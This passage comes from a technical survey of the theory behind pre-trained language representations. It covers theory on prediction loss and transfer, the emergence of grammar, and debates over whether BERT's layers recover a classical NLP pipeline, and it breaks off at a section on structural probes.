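where γ measures how well the pre-training text covers the text of the task. It equals 1 if the two have the same distribution. With γ = 1, the bounds for the two reviews are as follows.

| Weights | τ | Bound when ε = 0.02 | Bound when ε = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 and −1 | 0.775 | 0.975 | 0.875 |
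| +5 and −5 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Cutting ε from 0.02 to 0.005 halves the square-root term, from 0.2 to 0.1 with the small weights and from 1.0 to 0.5 with the large ones. Scoring every review zero gives a hinge loss of 1, so with the large weights the guarantee is almost useless at ε = 0.02 and somewhat useful at 0.005.

The proof takes three steps. First, the classification loss changes by no more than the score does, so it is enough to limit the difference between scores from the model's probabilities and scores from the true ones. Second, the average squared difference on film reviews is at most 1/γ times the average on all the pre-training text. Third, Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits the squared difference to 2B² times the excess loss. Taking the square root gives the bound.

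The second step assumes the worst case, in which all the model's errors fall on film reviews. If reviews made up a thousandth of the pre-training text, γ could be as low as 0.001 and the square-root term would be about 32 times larger. Saunshi and colleagues also proved a tighter version that accounts for where the errors fall, but the theorem is still more useful for showing what the error depends on than for predicting a real classifier's accuracy.

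### From probabilities to vectors

Probes read vectors of several hundred numbers, while BERT assigns probabilities to 30,000 word pieces. A vector that short cannot encode every possible distribution over the vocabulary, so even the best model of this kind may have some of the probabilities wrong. Saunshi and colleagues found that one quantity comes out right all the same. The model scores words as BERT does, so the score of word w is θ·φ_w, where θ is the vector for the context and φ_w the vector for the word. At the lowest loss, small changes to θ have no effect, and setting the derivative to zero gives

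Σ p(w)φ_w = Σ p*(w)φ_w,

where p is the model's distribution and p* the true one. In other words, the average word vector is the same whether the weighting comes from the model's probabilities or the true ones.

They call this average the conditional mean features. If "good" and "great" are both likely after a review, the average lies closer to their vectors. The main theorem gives these features the same bound as before, but ε is now measured from the best model that uses the same word vectors. The bound applies to tasks that a classifier can solve while giving similar weights to words with similar vectors.

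The theorem does not directly apply to θ, the context vector that probes normally use. Saunshi and colleagues extended it to θ by also assuming that the logarithm of the softmax denominator is a quadratic function of θ. The conditional mean features are then a linear function of θ, so a linear classifier can use either. In GPT-2, a next-word model from OpenAI, the quadratic function fitted well, but the best linear map from θ to the conditional mean features left 18% to 39% of their squared size unexplained.

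They also trained linear classifiers on several kinds of features from a small GPT-2. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Features | Film reviews | With prompt | News topics | With prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context vector | 87.5 | 89.4 | 90.7 | 91.1 |
| Conditional mean features | 83.3 | 87.3 | 84.6 | 88.2 |
| Probabilities of about 30 chosen words | 82.6 | 85.4 | 83.8 | 86.1 |
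| Random mixtures of all the probabilities | 67.5 | 76.4 | 58.5 | 63.7 |

The probabilities of about 30 relevant words were enough to achieve most of the accuracy, which is good evidence for the sentence-completion idea. The prompt improved every classifier, as expected if it makes those words more likely. The context vector did best in every column, even though the direct guarantee is for the conditional mean features, and Saunshi and colleagues could not explain why. They also treat the network as a black box and analyze only its output, so their argument gives no reason to expect useful vectors in the layers below.

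### Similar contexts and the cost of labels

The same reasoning in reverse shows why words that occur in similar contexts, like "mango" and "papaya", end up with similar vectors. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a context given a word equals the probability of the word given the context, times the probability of the context, divided by the probability of the word. So a model that accurately predicts words from contexts also accurately estimates which contexts each word occurs in. Wang (2026) made this precise for both next-word and masked-word prediction in *Learning Representations through Token Prediction*.

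Wang compares the contexts of two words using the Hellinger distance, H, where H² = 1 − Σ√(pq). For each context, p is its probability given the first word and q is its probability given the second, and the sum runs over all contexts. Suppose there are only three contexts. "Mango" occurs in them with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and "papaya" with 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, so the distance between them is about 0.07. If the probabilities for "invoice" are 0, 0.1 and 0.9, its distance from "mango" is about 0.71. The greatest possible distance is 1, for words that share no contexts.

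Wang proved that H is close to √(1 − e^(−cD)), where D is the squared distance between the two word vectors and c lies between two constants that depend on the model. Two words must therefore have nearby vectors if their contexts are similar and distant vectors if their contexts differ. The margin of error is √(ε/p), where ε is the average prediction error and p is the frequency of the rarer word. If ε is 0.0001, the margin is 0.1 when the rarer word makes up 1% of the text, but 1.0 when it occurs once in 10,000 words. A margin of 1.0 guarantees nothing, and most English words, including "mango", are rarer than that.

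In a simulation, Wang trained a small model to predict the next word in artificial text whose vocabulary fell into 16 groups, without labeling the groups. Groups whose contexts differed more tended to have vectors that were farther apart, with a rank correlation of 0.79 across the 120 pairs of groups. The theorem implies this general pattern, and the simulation shows that ordinary training can come fairly close to it, at least in text built for the purpose.

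These results are about the vectors for words in the vocabulary, which in BERT are the piece vectors that go into layer 0. For the vectors of words in context, Wang splits the excess error of a linear probe into two parts. The first comes from pre-training, and remains because the vectors do not arrange the contexts in a way that suits a linear classifier. The second comes from fitting the probe to a limited number of labelled examples, so it is the only part that more labels reduce.

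Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Provable Advantage of Unsupervised Pretraining*, used a similar division to work out when pre-training beats training on labels alone. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the error with pre-training is at most

√(C_Φ/m) + √(C_Ψ/n),

where m is the number of unlabelled examples, n the number of labelled ones, and C_Φ and C_Ψ measure how complicated the representation and the classifier are. Without pre-training, the labelled examples have to determine both, and the bound is √(C/n), where C is their combined complexity. Suppose C_Φ is a million, C_Ψ a thousand and C about the sum of the two. With a billion unlabelled examples and 10,000 labelled ones, the first bound is about 0.35 and the second about 10. This fits the finding that BERT's lead over other systems tends to be widest where labels are scarce, although BERT's results came from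 fine-tuning and the theory keeps the representation fixed.

Ge and colleagues also showed that unlabelled data can be useless. Suppose each example is a list of independent random numbers, and the label depends on some fixed combination of them. The examples contain no information about which combination determines the label, so even a billion of them would not help. Pre-training helps only if the structure of the text is related to the label.

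### Why grammar should emerge

BERT's masking would be rather wasteful if sentence completion were the whole explanation, because it hides words at random, and filling the gap in "I like ___ movie" with "this" gives no practice in judging films. Zhang and Hashimoto (2021), in *On the Inductive Bias of Masked Language Modeling*, tested how much the choice of hidden words matters. They continued BERT-base's pre-training in three ways, hiding only words relevant to the task (such as "wonderful" for film reviews), never hiding those words, or hiding words at random as usual. They then fine-tuned each version on film reviews and news topics, with 20 labelled examples for each task, and on detecting extremely partisan news, with 515.

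Hiding only the relevant words worked best, but the results of random masking were much closer to those of the version that never hid them. Even that version did better than BERT without the extra training, so the model must also learn something useful from predicting generic words. Zhang and Hashimoto lacked the resources to train BERT from scratch and started from a finished model, so the experiment may understate what the relevant words contribute early in training.

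Zhang and Hashimoto argue that predicting a word from all the others reveals which words depend directly on each other. Two words can occur together because they suit the same topic, as "surgeon" and "ward" do in a hospital story. But if the rest of the sentence already makes the topic clear, knowing one of them adds little to the prediction of the other. By contrast, a verb such as "represents" narrows down its possible objects even when the topic is known. Conditional mutual information measures this direct dependence as the average amount of information that one word gives about another when all the remaining words are visible. Zhang and Hashimoto proved that a model with a low masked-word loss must give good estimates of it. They also proved that a topic can distort the measure only to the extent that the remaining words leave the topic uncertain.

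To test whether these dependencies match grammar, they used BERT's predictions to estimate the measure for every pair of words in a sentence, then linked the words into the tree with the largest total. They compared these trees with dependency trees linguists had drawn for 389 newspaper sentences of up to ten words. Each score is the percentage of correct links, ignoring direction.

| Method | Correct links |
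|---|---|
| Random tree | 28.5 |
| Mutual information without the rest of the sentence | 33.9 |
| Linking each word to its neighbour | 54.1 |
| An unsupervised parser from 2004 | 55.9 |
| Conditional mutual information from BERT | 58.7 |

The rest of the sentence matters, since ordinary mutual information, which ignores it, does little better than chance. BERT's lead over linking adjacent words is only 4.6 points, but the two methods succeed on different links. BERT's predictions recovered 59% of the links between verbs and their direct objects, compared with 30% for adjacent words, and 43% of the links between joined words such as "apathy" and "boredom" in "apathy or boredom", compared with 8%. They recovered only 51% of the links involving numbers, compared with 93%. Some errors reflect a difference in definition. In one sentence the method linked "or" to "either", which depend on each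 other, though the linguists' tree does not connect them. Unlike the structural probe, this test used no probe trained on parse trees, so the agreement must come from BERT's own predictions.

We have a stronger reason to expect the network to learn grammar if probabilistic rules generated the text. Suppose each sentence starts from one hidden symbol, which expands into several more, and so on down to the words. The inside-outside algorithm then gives the best possible predictions of a missing word. Its inside pass works up from the words and calculates how likely each hidden symbol is to produce each stretch of the sentence. Its outside pass works back down and uses the surrounding text to rule out symbols that do not fit. A network with the lowest possible loss must make the same predictions as this algorithm, though it could calculate them in another way.

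Parley (2026), in *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models*, followed a network as it learned such a grammar. The grammar had three levels of rules, with eight symbols at each level, and every symbol expanded into two or three others. This gives 1,872 possible tree shapes and more sentences than any network could memorise. Parley trained transformers like GPT-2, with 6 or 12 layers, to predict the last symbol of a sentence. In the test sentences, every symbol expanded into three others, a tree shape found in only about one in 8,000 training sentences.

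The loss fell in steps, and Parley could calculate the height of each one. At first, the network used only the last two visible symbols. The final symbol may belong to a group of two or a group of three, so by Parley's formula the network should be about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 3.4 equally likely symbols. Learning to tell the groups apart reduces this to 2. Linear probes could first read the hidden symbol above the second-to-last group from the network's vectors when the loss reached this second step. At the next step they could also read the symbol above the group before that, and at the last step a more abstract symbol covering the first nine positions.

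The most abstract symbol was readable from about the middle layer onwards in both the 6-layer and the 12-layer network, and the second half of each network gradually improved the final prediction. This division resembles the algorithm's two passes. The arrangement also depended on the training text. When every training sentence had the same tree shape, a three-layer network learned the grammar with one layer for each level of rules. When the shapes varied, Parley could not get a three-layer network to reach the best possible loss, even after making it wider and training it longer.

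This is some of the clearest evidence that predicting words can by itself produce grammatical features, because the true grammar and the lowest possible loss are both known. However, the networks read only from left to right and predicted a single position, and English is much less tidy than Parley's grammar. General theory is still far from explaining layers. *Theoretical Foundations of Representation Learning using Unlabeled Data* (Esser, Fleissner and Ghoshdastidar, 2025) lists as an open question whether depth and attention have any provable benefit over simpler methods for learning from unlabelled data.

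### Equal loss, unequal transfer

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) found in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* that two networks with the same loss can transfer differently, so transfer depends on more than good word probabilities. They generated text from an artificial grammar, so that they knew the true word probabilities, and trained transformers to predict masked words until the loss was almost as low as possible. They then tested how well a linear probe could identify hidden grammar symbols from each network's vectors. One network was trained normally, while another had an extra objective that made its vectors worse for such tasks but barely changed its loss. For comparison, they also gave the probe the true word probabilities, as if from a network that had stored them in a lookup table.

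| Source of the features | Pre-training loss | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 3.204 | 89.9 | 49.2 |
| Training with the harmful objective | 3.206 | 83.1 | 42.3 |
| True probabilities | 3.196 | 71.2 | 39.7 |

The true probabilities have the lowest possible loss but gave the worst results. This is consistent with Saunshi and colleagues' theorem, which limits how badly a classifier can do but allows other features to do better. Still, the result means the theorem cannot be the full explanation, and it agrees with their finding that GPT-2's context vectors beat features derived from its probabilities. On three kinds of generated text, larger networks also did 2.0 to 6.9 points better than smaller ones with nearly the same loss.

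Part of the reason is that the loss does not uniquely determine the vectors. Wang points out that multiplying every context vector by an invertible matrix, and adjusting the word vectors to match, leaves all the predictions unchanged. A linear probe could undo that change, so the gaps in the table must have another cause. One possibility is that the vectors contain information that the word predictor ignores.

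Liu and colleagues propose that training favours some solutions over others with the same loss. They measured flatness, which is how little the loss rises when the weights change slightly. On a third task, the normal network scored 55.7 and the network with the harmful objective scored 50.2, and the loss surface was more than twice as sharp around the second network. They also proved that a simple form of gradient descent drifts towards flatter solutions. Even a perfect model cannot predict the next word with certainty, so each batch of text still changes the weights slightly, and these changes gradually move the network through the set of solutions with the same loss.

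Liu and colleagues' proof that flatness helps covers only a toy language, made of strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. A network can find a hidden bracket by counting the others, which takes two units, or by combining the outputs of many random units. Both methods predict perfectly, but the flattest solution is one that counts, and it also works on strings where the brackets do not balance. It is uncertain whether the same preference for flatness shaped BERT. The proof that training drifts toward flatter solutions assumes a simpler training method than the one used in the experiments, and the experiments used generated text because reaching the lowest possible loss on real text would take too much computation.

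### What masking does not teach

A model can have a near-perfect masked-word loss and still get some properties of the text wrong, which *An Identifiability Theory of Masked Prediction* (Cai and Shi, 2026) calls mode blindness. In the paper's example, half of a corpus is computer code and half is prose, but a model behaves as if 90% were code. When every word is hidden, this mistake adds about 0.51 to the loss. But if the visible words are a million times more likely in code than in prose, the correct probability of code is 99.9999% and the model's is 99.99999%, so the mistake adds almost nothing to the loss.

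They proved that how much a mistake in the proportions of text types adds to the loss depends on how uncertain the type remains given the visible words. If the mask always leaves plenty of context that identifies the type, the extra loss shrinks exponentially with the amount of context, while the error in the proportions stays the same size. The proportions become recoverable if the mask sometimes hides nearly every word. But a low loss guarantees an accurate model of the text as a whole, whatever the model's errors, only if the mask sometimes hides every word.

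BERT selects only 15% of the word pieces to predict, so its training does little to teach it how common each type of text is. This should hardly matter for most downstream tasks. Judging a film review, for example, depends on what the review's own words imply, and masking trains BERT to make that kind of prediction. The gap would matter more for a model meant to generate text from scratch, which would have to produce code and prose in the right proportions.

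The share of hidden words also affects how much a network can learn from each sentence, because hiding more gives it more words to predict but less context to predict them from. Dong, Wang and Kluger (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing Mask-Based Pretraining towards Universal Representations*, analysed this trade-off in linear regression, where exact calculations are possible. When the hidden and visible features were independent, masking gave little improvement over always predicting zero. When they depended on each other, and the model had more weights than training examples, there could be a best share to hide. The best share was higher for features that were strongly tied to the rest of the data.

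No single masking rate is therefore best for every task, and the best rate also depends on the size of the model. Dong and colleagues compared their curves with published results for BERT models trained at different masking rates and found a similar pattern, in which the effect of the rate varied from test to test. They then drew the rate at random from a range during training, which gave better results than a fixed rate on text, images and DNA sequences.

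## The layer-by-layer test of eight language tasks

Predicting words can produce grammatical features, but we need separate tests to find which layers of BERT contain them. Older language programs often tagged parts of speech first, then parsed the sentence, then labelled names and semantic roles, and finally worked out which expressions referred to the same thing. Each stage used the results of the earlier ones. *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) reported that BERT's layers handle these tasks in roughly the same order. Many researchers accepted the claim, but a later re-analysis found that the evidence for it was much weaker than it had seemed.

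### Edge probing

The experiment uses edge probing, which Tenney and colleagues had introduced in *What do you learn from context?* to compare very different tasks with one kind of probe. They turn every annotation into a label on one span of text or a pair of spans. To identify a semantic role in a sentence containing "eat strawberry ice cream", the probe receives only the vectors for "eat" and "strawberry ice cream", and has to predict that the ice cream is the thing eaten.

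Spans differ in length, so the probe reduces each one to a single vector, using a weighted average whose weights depend on the span's words. It then joins the vectors for the two spans and passes them through a small two-layer network, which gives a separate yes-or-no probability for each possible label.

The researchers give the probe the correct spans, which makes the tasks easier than they are for a full parser. In "Atmosphere is always fun", for example, the probe is given "Atmosphere" and the word it depends on, "fun", and only needs to name the relation between them. The table gives an example of each task and the F1 scores of two probes on BERT-large, one using only layer 0 and the other using a learned mixture of all the layers.

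| Task | Example | Label | Layer 0 | All layers | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | "brand" | noun | 88.1 | 96.9 | 8.8 |
| Constituents | "is a global brand" | verb phrase | 69.0 | 87.0 | 18.0 |
| Dependencies | "Atmosphere", "fun" | subject | 80.2 | 95.4 | 15.2 |
| Entities | "Disney" | organisation | 91.8 | 96.5 | 4.7 |
| Semantic roles | "pushed", "Mary" | the one who acts | 76.5 | 92.3 | 15.8 |
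| Coreference | "Disney", "it" | same thing | 75.7 | 91.4 | 15.7 |
| Proto-roles | "endorsed", "It" | aware of the event | 79.6 | 85.8 | 6.2 |
| Relations | "burst", "pressure" | effect and cause | 56.2 | 82.4 | 26.2 |

Constituents are the phrases that make up a sentence. Proto-roles are properties of a participant in an event, such as whether it was aware of the event or changed state.

Context helped on every task. It removed 74% of layer 0's errors on parts of speech and 57% on entities, but only 30% on proto-roles.

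Tenney and colleagues concluded that context adds more information about grammar than about meaning. Their results on semantic roles support this. BERT-large gained 18.3 points on core roles, such as the one who acts, which are closely tied to grammar, and 10.0 points on other roles, such as purpose or cause. But the conclusion fits ELMo better than BERT. ELMo gained only 8.7 points on coreference, while BERT-large gained about as much on coreference as on dependencies. Harder pronouns remained difficult even for BERT-large, which scored 61.4, with a margin of error of about 6 points, on a set of pronoun puzzles like the earlier one about Sid and Mark. BERT-base scored 54.9, hardly better than its own layer 0.

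The large gain on relations may depend less on meaning than it seems to, because a word elsewhere in the sentence, such as "caused", often indicates the relation. A probe on context-free vectors recovered more than 70% of ELMo's gain on this task when Tenney and colleagues gave it an unordered list of the sentence's words.

Much of the useful context is also in nearby words. A probe that used ELMo's context-free vectors for the span and two words on either side closed 79% of the gap to the full ELMo, averaged over the tasks. It closed the whole gap on constituents but left more of it on coreference and proto-roles. If many examples need only a few neighbouring words, a network may be able to resolve them in its first layers, whatever the task.

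### Measuring where a task belongs

Tenney, Das and Pavlick applied these probes to frozen BERT models, mainly BERT-large, and used two measures of where each task belongs. One of them comes from the mixture of layers. The vector that the probe receives for a word is

h = γ Σ s_ℓ h_ℓ,

where h_ℓ is the word's vector at layer ℓ, γ is a learned scale, and the mixing weights s_ℓ are positive and add up to 1. The probe learns a separate set of weights for each task, and a large weight suggests that the layer contains useful information for it. The centre of gravity is the average layer number under these weights, Σ ℓ s_ℓ.

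The other measure asks how many layers a probe needs. A single layer would not be a reliable guide, because the information may be spread over several layers and BERT may discard some of it higher up. The researchers therefore trained a series of probes for each task. One had only layer 0, the next had layers 0 and 1, and so on up to the top. The gain from layer ℓ is

Δ_ℓ = Score_ℓ − Score_(ℓ−1),

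where Score_ℓ is the F1 score of the probe with all layers up to ℓ. The expected layer is Σ ℓ Δ_ℓ / Σ Δ_ℓ, with both sums starting at layer 1. It is roughly the average layer at which the probe starts to get an example right, leaving out examples that need no context and those it never gets right.

Here are invented results for a model with four layers above the word vectors.

| | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
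|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, mixing weight | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Part of speech, cumulative score | 88 | 94 | 96 | 97 | 97 |
| Coreference, mixing weight | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Coreference, cumulative score | 75 | 79 | 82 | 88 | 91 |

For part of speech, the centre of gravity is 1 × 0.40 + 2 × 0.30 + 3 × 0.15 + 4 × 0.05 = 1.65. The gains from layers 1 to 4 are 6, 2, 1 and 0, so the expected layer is (6 + 4 + 3 + 0)/9, or about 1.4. For coreference, the centre of gravity is 2.70. The gains are 4, 3, 6 and 3, so the expected layer is (4 + 6 + 18 + 12)/16 = 2.5. Coreference comes later than part of speech on both measures, although a quarter of its gain comes from layer 1.

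### The order in BERT

Tenney, Das and Pavlick reported that both measures gave the same order on BERT-large, with parts of speech first, followed by constituents, dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. The 12-layer BERT-base had the same general order, and each task appeared about the same fraction of the way up the network. A task concentrated around layer 16 of BERT-large would therefore be near layer 8 of BERT-base.

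The other three tasks fit the pattern less neatly. The probes got many entity labels right from layer 1 but kept improving through the upper layers, perhaps because distinguishing an organisation from a country or city takes more context. For relations and proto-roles, the mixing weights were close to uniform and nearly every layer added something. The researchers could not tell whether BERT represents these properties poorly or whether information about meaning is inherently harder to localise. The position of semantic roles among the layers also depends on the annotation scheme.

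For many tasks, the gains were largest in layers 1 to 7, but the mixing weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. So a property can be easiest to read many layers after most of the information about it has appeared. Tenney, Das and Pavlick suggest that simple clues are enough to guess many of the answers early, while harder examples need more layers. The largest weights tended to be at or just after the highest layers that still improved the score.

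At layer 0, before BERT adds context from surrounding words, the probe already got 89% of part-of-speech tags right. Part-of-speech tagging's early place in the order therefore depends on the minority of words that need context.

Individual sentences do not always follow the average order. Tenney, Das and Pavlick searched for sentences with several ambiguous labels and traced the predictions of the cumulative probes through BERT-base. One sentence, about a baseball player, begins "he smoked toronto in the playoffs". The probes first labelled "toronto" as a place, and by layer 2 or 3 they also labelled it as the thing that got "smoked", or beaten. Between layers 3 and 7, the entity label changed from a place to an organisation, which is correct because "toronto" here is a team. In another sentence, "china today" is the name of a television network. The probes first labelled "today" as a common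 noun and a date, but later labelled "china today" as a name and the network as the one that acts.

Tenney, Das and Pavlick interpret the Toronto example as BERT using a semantic role to correct an earlier decision about the entity, but the predictions only show that one label changed after the other. Each layer's prediction also comes from a separately trained probe, so differences between probes may explain some of the changes. Other sentences did follow the usual order. In "he would not stop to help him either", the probes labelled "to help him" as a purpose in layers 5 to 7, and the prediction that "he" and "him" were different people settled at layer 8.

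### Surface, grammar and meaning

Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah (2019), in *What does BERT learn about the structure of language?*, made a broader version of the same claim. They placed surface information in BERT's lower layers, syntactic information in the middle and semantic information at the top. For each layer of BERT-base, they trained classifiers to predict ten properties of the whole sentence from the start marker's vector. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

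| Task | Group | Layer 1 | Best layer | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | surface | 93.9 | 96.2 (layer 3) | 69.5 |
| Which word is present | surface | 24.9 | 69.8 (layer 4) | 49.1 |
| Depth of the parse tree | syntactic | 35.9 | 41.3 (layer 6) | 34.7 |
| Sequence of top-level phrases | syntactic | 63.6 | 84.1 (layer 7) | 76.5 |
| Neighbouring words swapped | syntactic | 50.3 | 87.0 (layer 9) | 86.4 |
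| Tense | semantic | 82.2 | 90.0 (layer 9) | 89.5 |
| Subject singular or plural | semantic | 77.6 | 88.1 (layer 6) | 84.0 |
| Object singular or plural | semantic | 76.7 | 82.2 (layer 7) | 78.7 |
| Noun or verb replaced at random | semantic | 49.9 | 65.2 (layer 12) | 65.2 |
| Joined clauses swapped | semantic | 53.9 | 78.7 (layer 9) | 74.9 |

The surface tasks clearly did best in the lower layers. At layer 12, an untrained BERT was 21 points better than the trained one at predicting sentence length, which fits Zhang and Bowman's evidence that training replaces some surface detail. But the syntactic and semantic tasks are hard to separate, because all of them except the one with randomly replaced words peak between layers 6 and 9. Some of the peaks are also very slight. The tense classifier scored 89.8 at layer 6 and 89.9 at layer 11. The groups are open to question too, since tense and number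 are arguably part of grammar.

Jawahar and colleagues also tested subject-verb agreement, and the results suggest another reason why some tasks need more layers. They hid the verb and trained a classifier on the vector at its position to predict whether the verb should be singular or plural. When no nouns of the opposite number stood between the subject and the verb, the classifier was right 90.9% of the time at layer 1 and 95.7% at layer 8. With four such nouns in between, it was right only 20% of the time at layer 1, presumably because it followed the nearer nouns, and 48.9% at layer 9, still no better than guessing. The grammatical rule is the same in all these sentences, so the extra layers help because the examples are harder, not because they belong to a higher level of language.

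### Testing the order statistically

Tenney, Das and Pavlick identified the order mostly by looking at their results. Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, tested it statistically by calculating how well each of the original measures correlated with the eight tasks' positions in the traditional pipeline. The correlation with the centre of gravity was weak (r = 0.319, p = 0.44), and one at least this strong would be common even if the two were unrelated. The correlation with the expected layer was very strong (r = 0.933, p = 0.0005).

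The weak result is partly due to proto-roles and relations, which come at the end of the pipeline in this analysis. If the mixing weights are equal for layers 0 to 24, the centre of gravity is 12, so tasks with nearly uniform weights end up near the middle wherever they belong in the pipeline. Tenney, Das and Pavlick had not placed these two tasks in their order, so including them makes the test stricter than their claim requires. The test still shows that the centre of gravity can't be used to order all eight tasks.

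Niu and colleagues reject the expected layer despite its strong correlation, arguing that it means little when the gains are spread across the whole network. If relations gained 6 points at every layer of the invented model, their expected layer would be 2.5, the same as for coreference, although no layer would matter more than any other. Niu and colleagues consider coreference, proto-roles and relations impossible to localise. This is debatable for coreference, because BERT's mixing weights for it were more concentrated than ELMo's, and some of BERT's attention heads link coreferring words directly.

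Niu and colleagues also object to doing arithmetic with layer numbers, which give the order of the layers but not the distances between them. The expected-layer formula gives a point gained at layer 20 twenty times the weight of a point gained at layer 1. They compare this to torque, the turning effect of a force, which grows with distance from the pivot. A task that gains 10 points at layer 1 and 2 points at layer 20 has an expected layer of about 4.2, although it gains nothing around layer 4.

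The choice of scale can even reverse the order of two tasks. Suppose one task gains only at layer 3 and another gains equally at layers 1 and 4. Their expected layers are 3 and 2.5. If we count the top layer as 6 instead of 4, because more processing happens there, the second task's expected layer becomes 3.5. The order stays the same under any such scale only if the same task has completed at least as large a share of its total gain as the other at every layer.

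Tasks later in the pipeline also tend to have gains spread more evenly over the layers. Niu and colleagues measured how far each task's gains were from an even spread, and this distance correlated with the pipeline order at r = −0.869. Since gains are usually largest near the bottom, spreading them more evenly raises the expected layer, even if the task isn't concentrated in any particular higher layer.

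To avoid averaging layer numbers, Niu and colleagues ranked the layers by their gains and compared this ranking with the order of the layers using Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. Here, τ is 1 if the gains shrink at every layer and close to 0 if they show no trend, so tasks that depend on deep layers should have low values. Parts of speech had the highest value, at 0.659, and relations the lowest, at 0.261. But coreference, at 0.428, was shallower than semantic roles, at 0.333, and about level with constituents, at 0.413. Every task had its largest gain within the first four layers, and six of the eight had it in the first layer.

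Niu and colleagues concluded that the evidence for a pipeline was inconclusive. The results are equally consistent with surface, syntactic and semantic information running in parallel through all the layers, with the semantic information more evenly spread.

They then used τ to compare the best layer for each of Jawahar and colleagues' tasks with the task's group, numbered 1 for surface, 2 for syntactic and 3 for semantic. With all ten tasks, τ was 0.596, a moderate correlation. Without the two surface tasks, it fell to 0.269. When they assigned each task a different layer, choosing the assignment with the highest combined accuracy, τ was 0.455 with all ten tasks and 0.049 without the surface tasks. Almost all of the ordering by group came from the difference between surface tasks and the rest.

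### Variation between sentences and training runs

Tenney, Das and Pavlick use the same mixing weights for every sentence, but Niu and colleagues designed a probe called GridLoc whose weights can vary between sentences. Within each layer, a small recurrent network gives every word piece a weight, which is used to compute a weighted average of the vectors. A second set of weights then combines the layers' averages, and a classifier makes its prediction from the result. The weights show which layers and which words the probe relies on.

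The researchers applied GridLoc to the same ten sentence tasks with BERT-base. They repeated each experiment with 20 random seeds, which change the probe's starting weights, and recorded the results after each of 30 passes through the training data, for a total of 600 results per task. The correlation between the highest-weighted layer and the task's group was again moderate, at τ = 0.503, and fell to 0.134 without the surface tasks.

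The preferred layer also varied from sentence to sentence, with a standard deviation of 2.4 layers for tense and more than one layer for six of the ten tasks. This spread depended on the random seed. On swapped words, the standard deviation was 2.16 layers with one seed and 0.78 with another, and only the first run had a cluster of sentences that favoured layer 12. In one run on randomly replaced words, the weights did not settle until about the fifteenth pass through the data. A single training run can therefore give a misleading picture of where BERT stores information.

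The most heavily weighted words were much more stable. In most sentences, GridLoc put most of its weight on the same word piece at every layer, and that piece made linguistic sense for the task. For tense it was the verb or its ending, for the subject's number the subject noun, and for swapped clauses the conjunction. This stability is less surprising than the variation between layers, because a past-tense ending already identifies the tense at layer 0, and the skip connections can carry that information upwards.

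The exception was tree depth, for which GridLoc gave the most weight to different parts of speech at different layers. On average, prepositions received their greatest weight at layer 3.2, verbs at 5.0 and nouns at 7.3, even though the traditional pipeline makes all these distinctions at the same stage. Niu and colleagues could not explain how this pattern relates to tree depth. They also acknowledge that researchers still dispute whether attention weights reliably show which information a network uses.

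### What remains of the pipeline claim

The evidence is strongest that surface details, such as sentence length, are easiest to read in the lower layers. There is also some support for the claim that probes, on average, need more layers to resolve coreference than to identify parts of speech. But the evidence does not show that BERT has separate stages for grammar and meaning. *When Models Know More Than They Say* (2026), which examines how language models handle analogies, still uses a method based on edge probing, but cites Niu and colleagues' warning that layer effects may be artefacts of word position and training.

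A task's place in the network is hard to define. In a hand-built pipeline, part-of-speech tagging happens at the stage that adds the tags, even if later stages keep them. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2022), in *Where Does Linguistic Information Emerge in Neural Language Models?*, therefore measured how much each layer adds to the one before it. They trained probes to find a word's parent, which is the word it depends on, and its grandparent, which is the parent's own parent and should take more processing to find. In the English BERT-base, accuracy was highest at layer 5 for parents and layer 6 for grandparents, but the largest gain for both was at layer 1. The first three layers provided 79% of the total gain for parents and 57% for grandparents, so by this measure grandparents came later, as expected.

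The expected pattern did not hold for parts of speech. A word used with an unusual tag, such as "back" as a verb, should need more context than one with its most frequent tag. Across BERT models for seven languages, accuracy on unusual tags peaked later, at layer 6.1 on average compared with 3.6 for the most frequent tags. But the largest gain in accuracy came earlier for unusual tags, at layer 1.3 compared with 2.1. Kunz and Kuhlmann suspect that the most helpful features are fairly shallow, since the biggest improvement often comes as soon as the network can use any context. The results also varied a good deal between the seven models.

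In *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place*, Fayyaz, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2021) pointed out a separate problem with mixing weights. If one layer's vectors are a tenth as long as another's, the probe has to give that layer ten times the weight for it to contribute equally. BERT's vectors have similar lengths at every layer, so the problem is smaller than for some later models, but Fayyaz and colleagues warn that even small differences might affect the results.

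In other experiments, the weights did not favour low layers even for simple grammatical properties. Across the 247 probing tasks in *Morphosyntactic probing of multilingual BERT models* (2023), multilingual BERT's largest layer weight on any task was at most 2.22 times the smallest. In the 50 tasks with the most uneven weights, the higher layers received more weight, the opposite of what we would expect from a pipeline. *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) reports that the most useful neurons for linguistic tasks were spread across all of BERT's layers, while in other models they were concentrated in fewer layers.

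Even within one task, the best layer can depend on the label. De Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim (2020), in *What's so special about BERT's layers?*, found roughly the pipeline order in a Dutch BERT and in multilingual BERT applied to Dutch. But nouns reached their best scores early, while verbs continued to improve for several more layers, and adjectives and adverbs became harder to identify in the upper layers. These differences came from a small share of the text, because for 85% of the test words, the probes on every layer of both models, including layer 0, chose the right tag.

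## Recovering parse trees from word vectors

An edge probe takes two words that linguists have already linked and labels the link, so it cannot show whether BERT's vectors encode which words are linked. In *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, Hewitt and Manning (2019) designed a probe that recovers the links of a whole dependency tree from the distances between word vectors alone.

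### From distances to a tree

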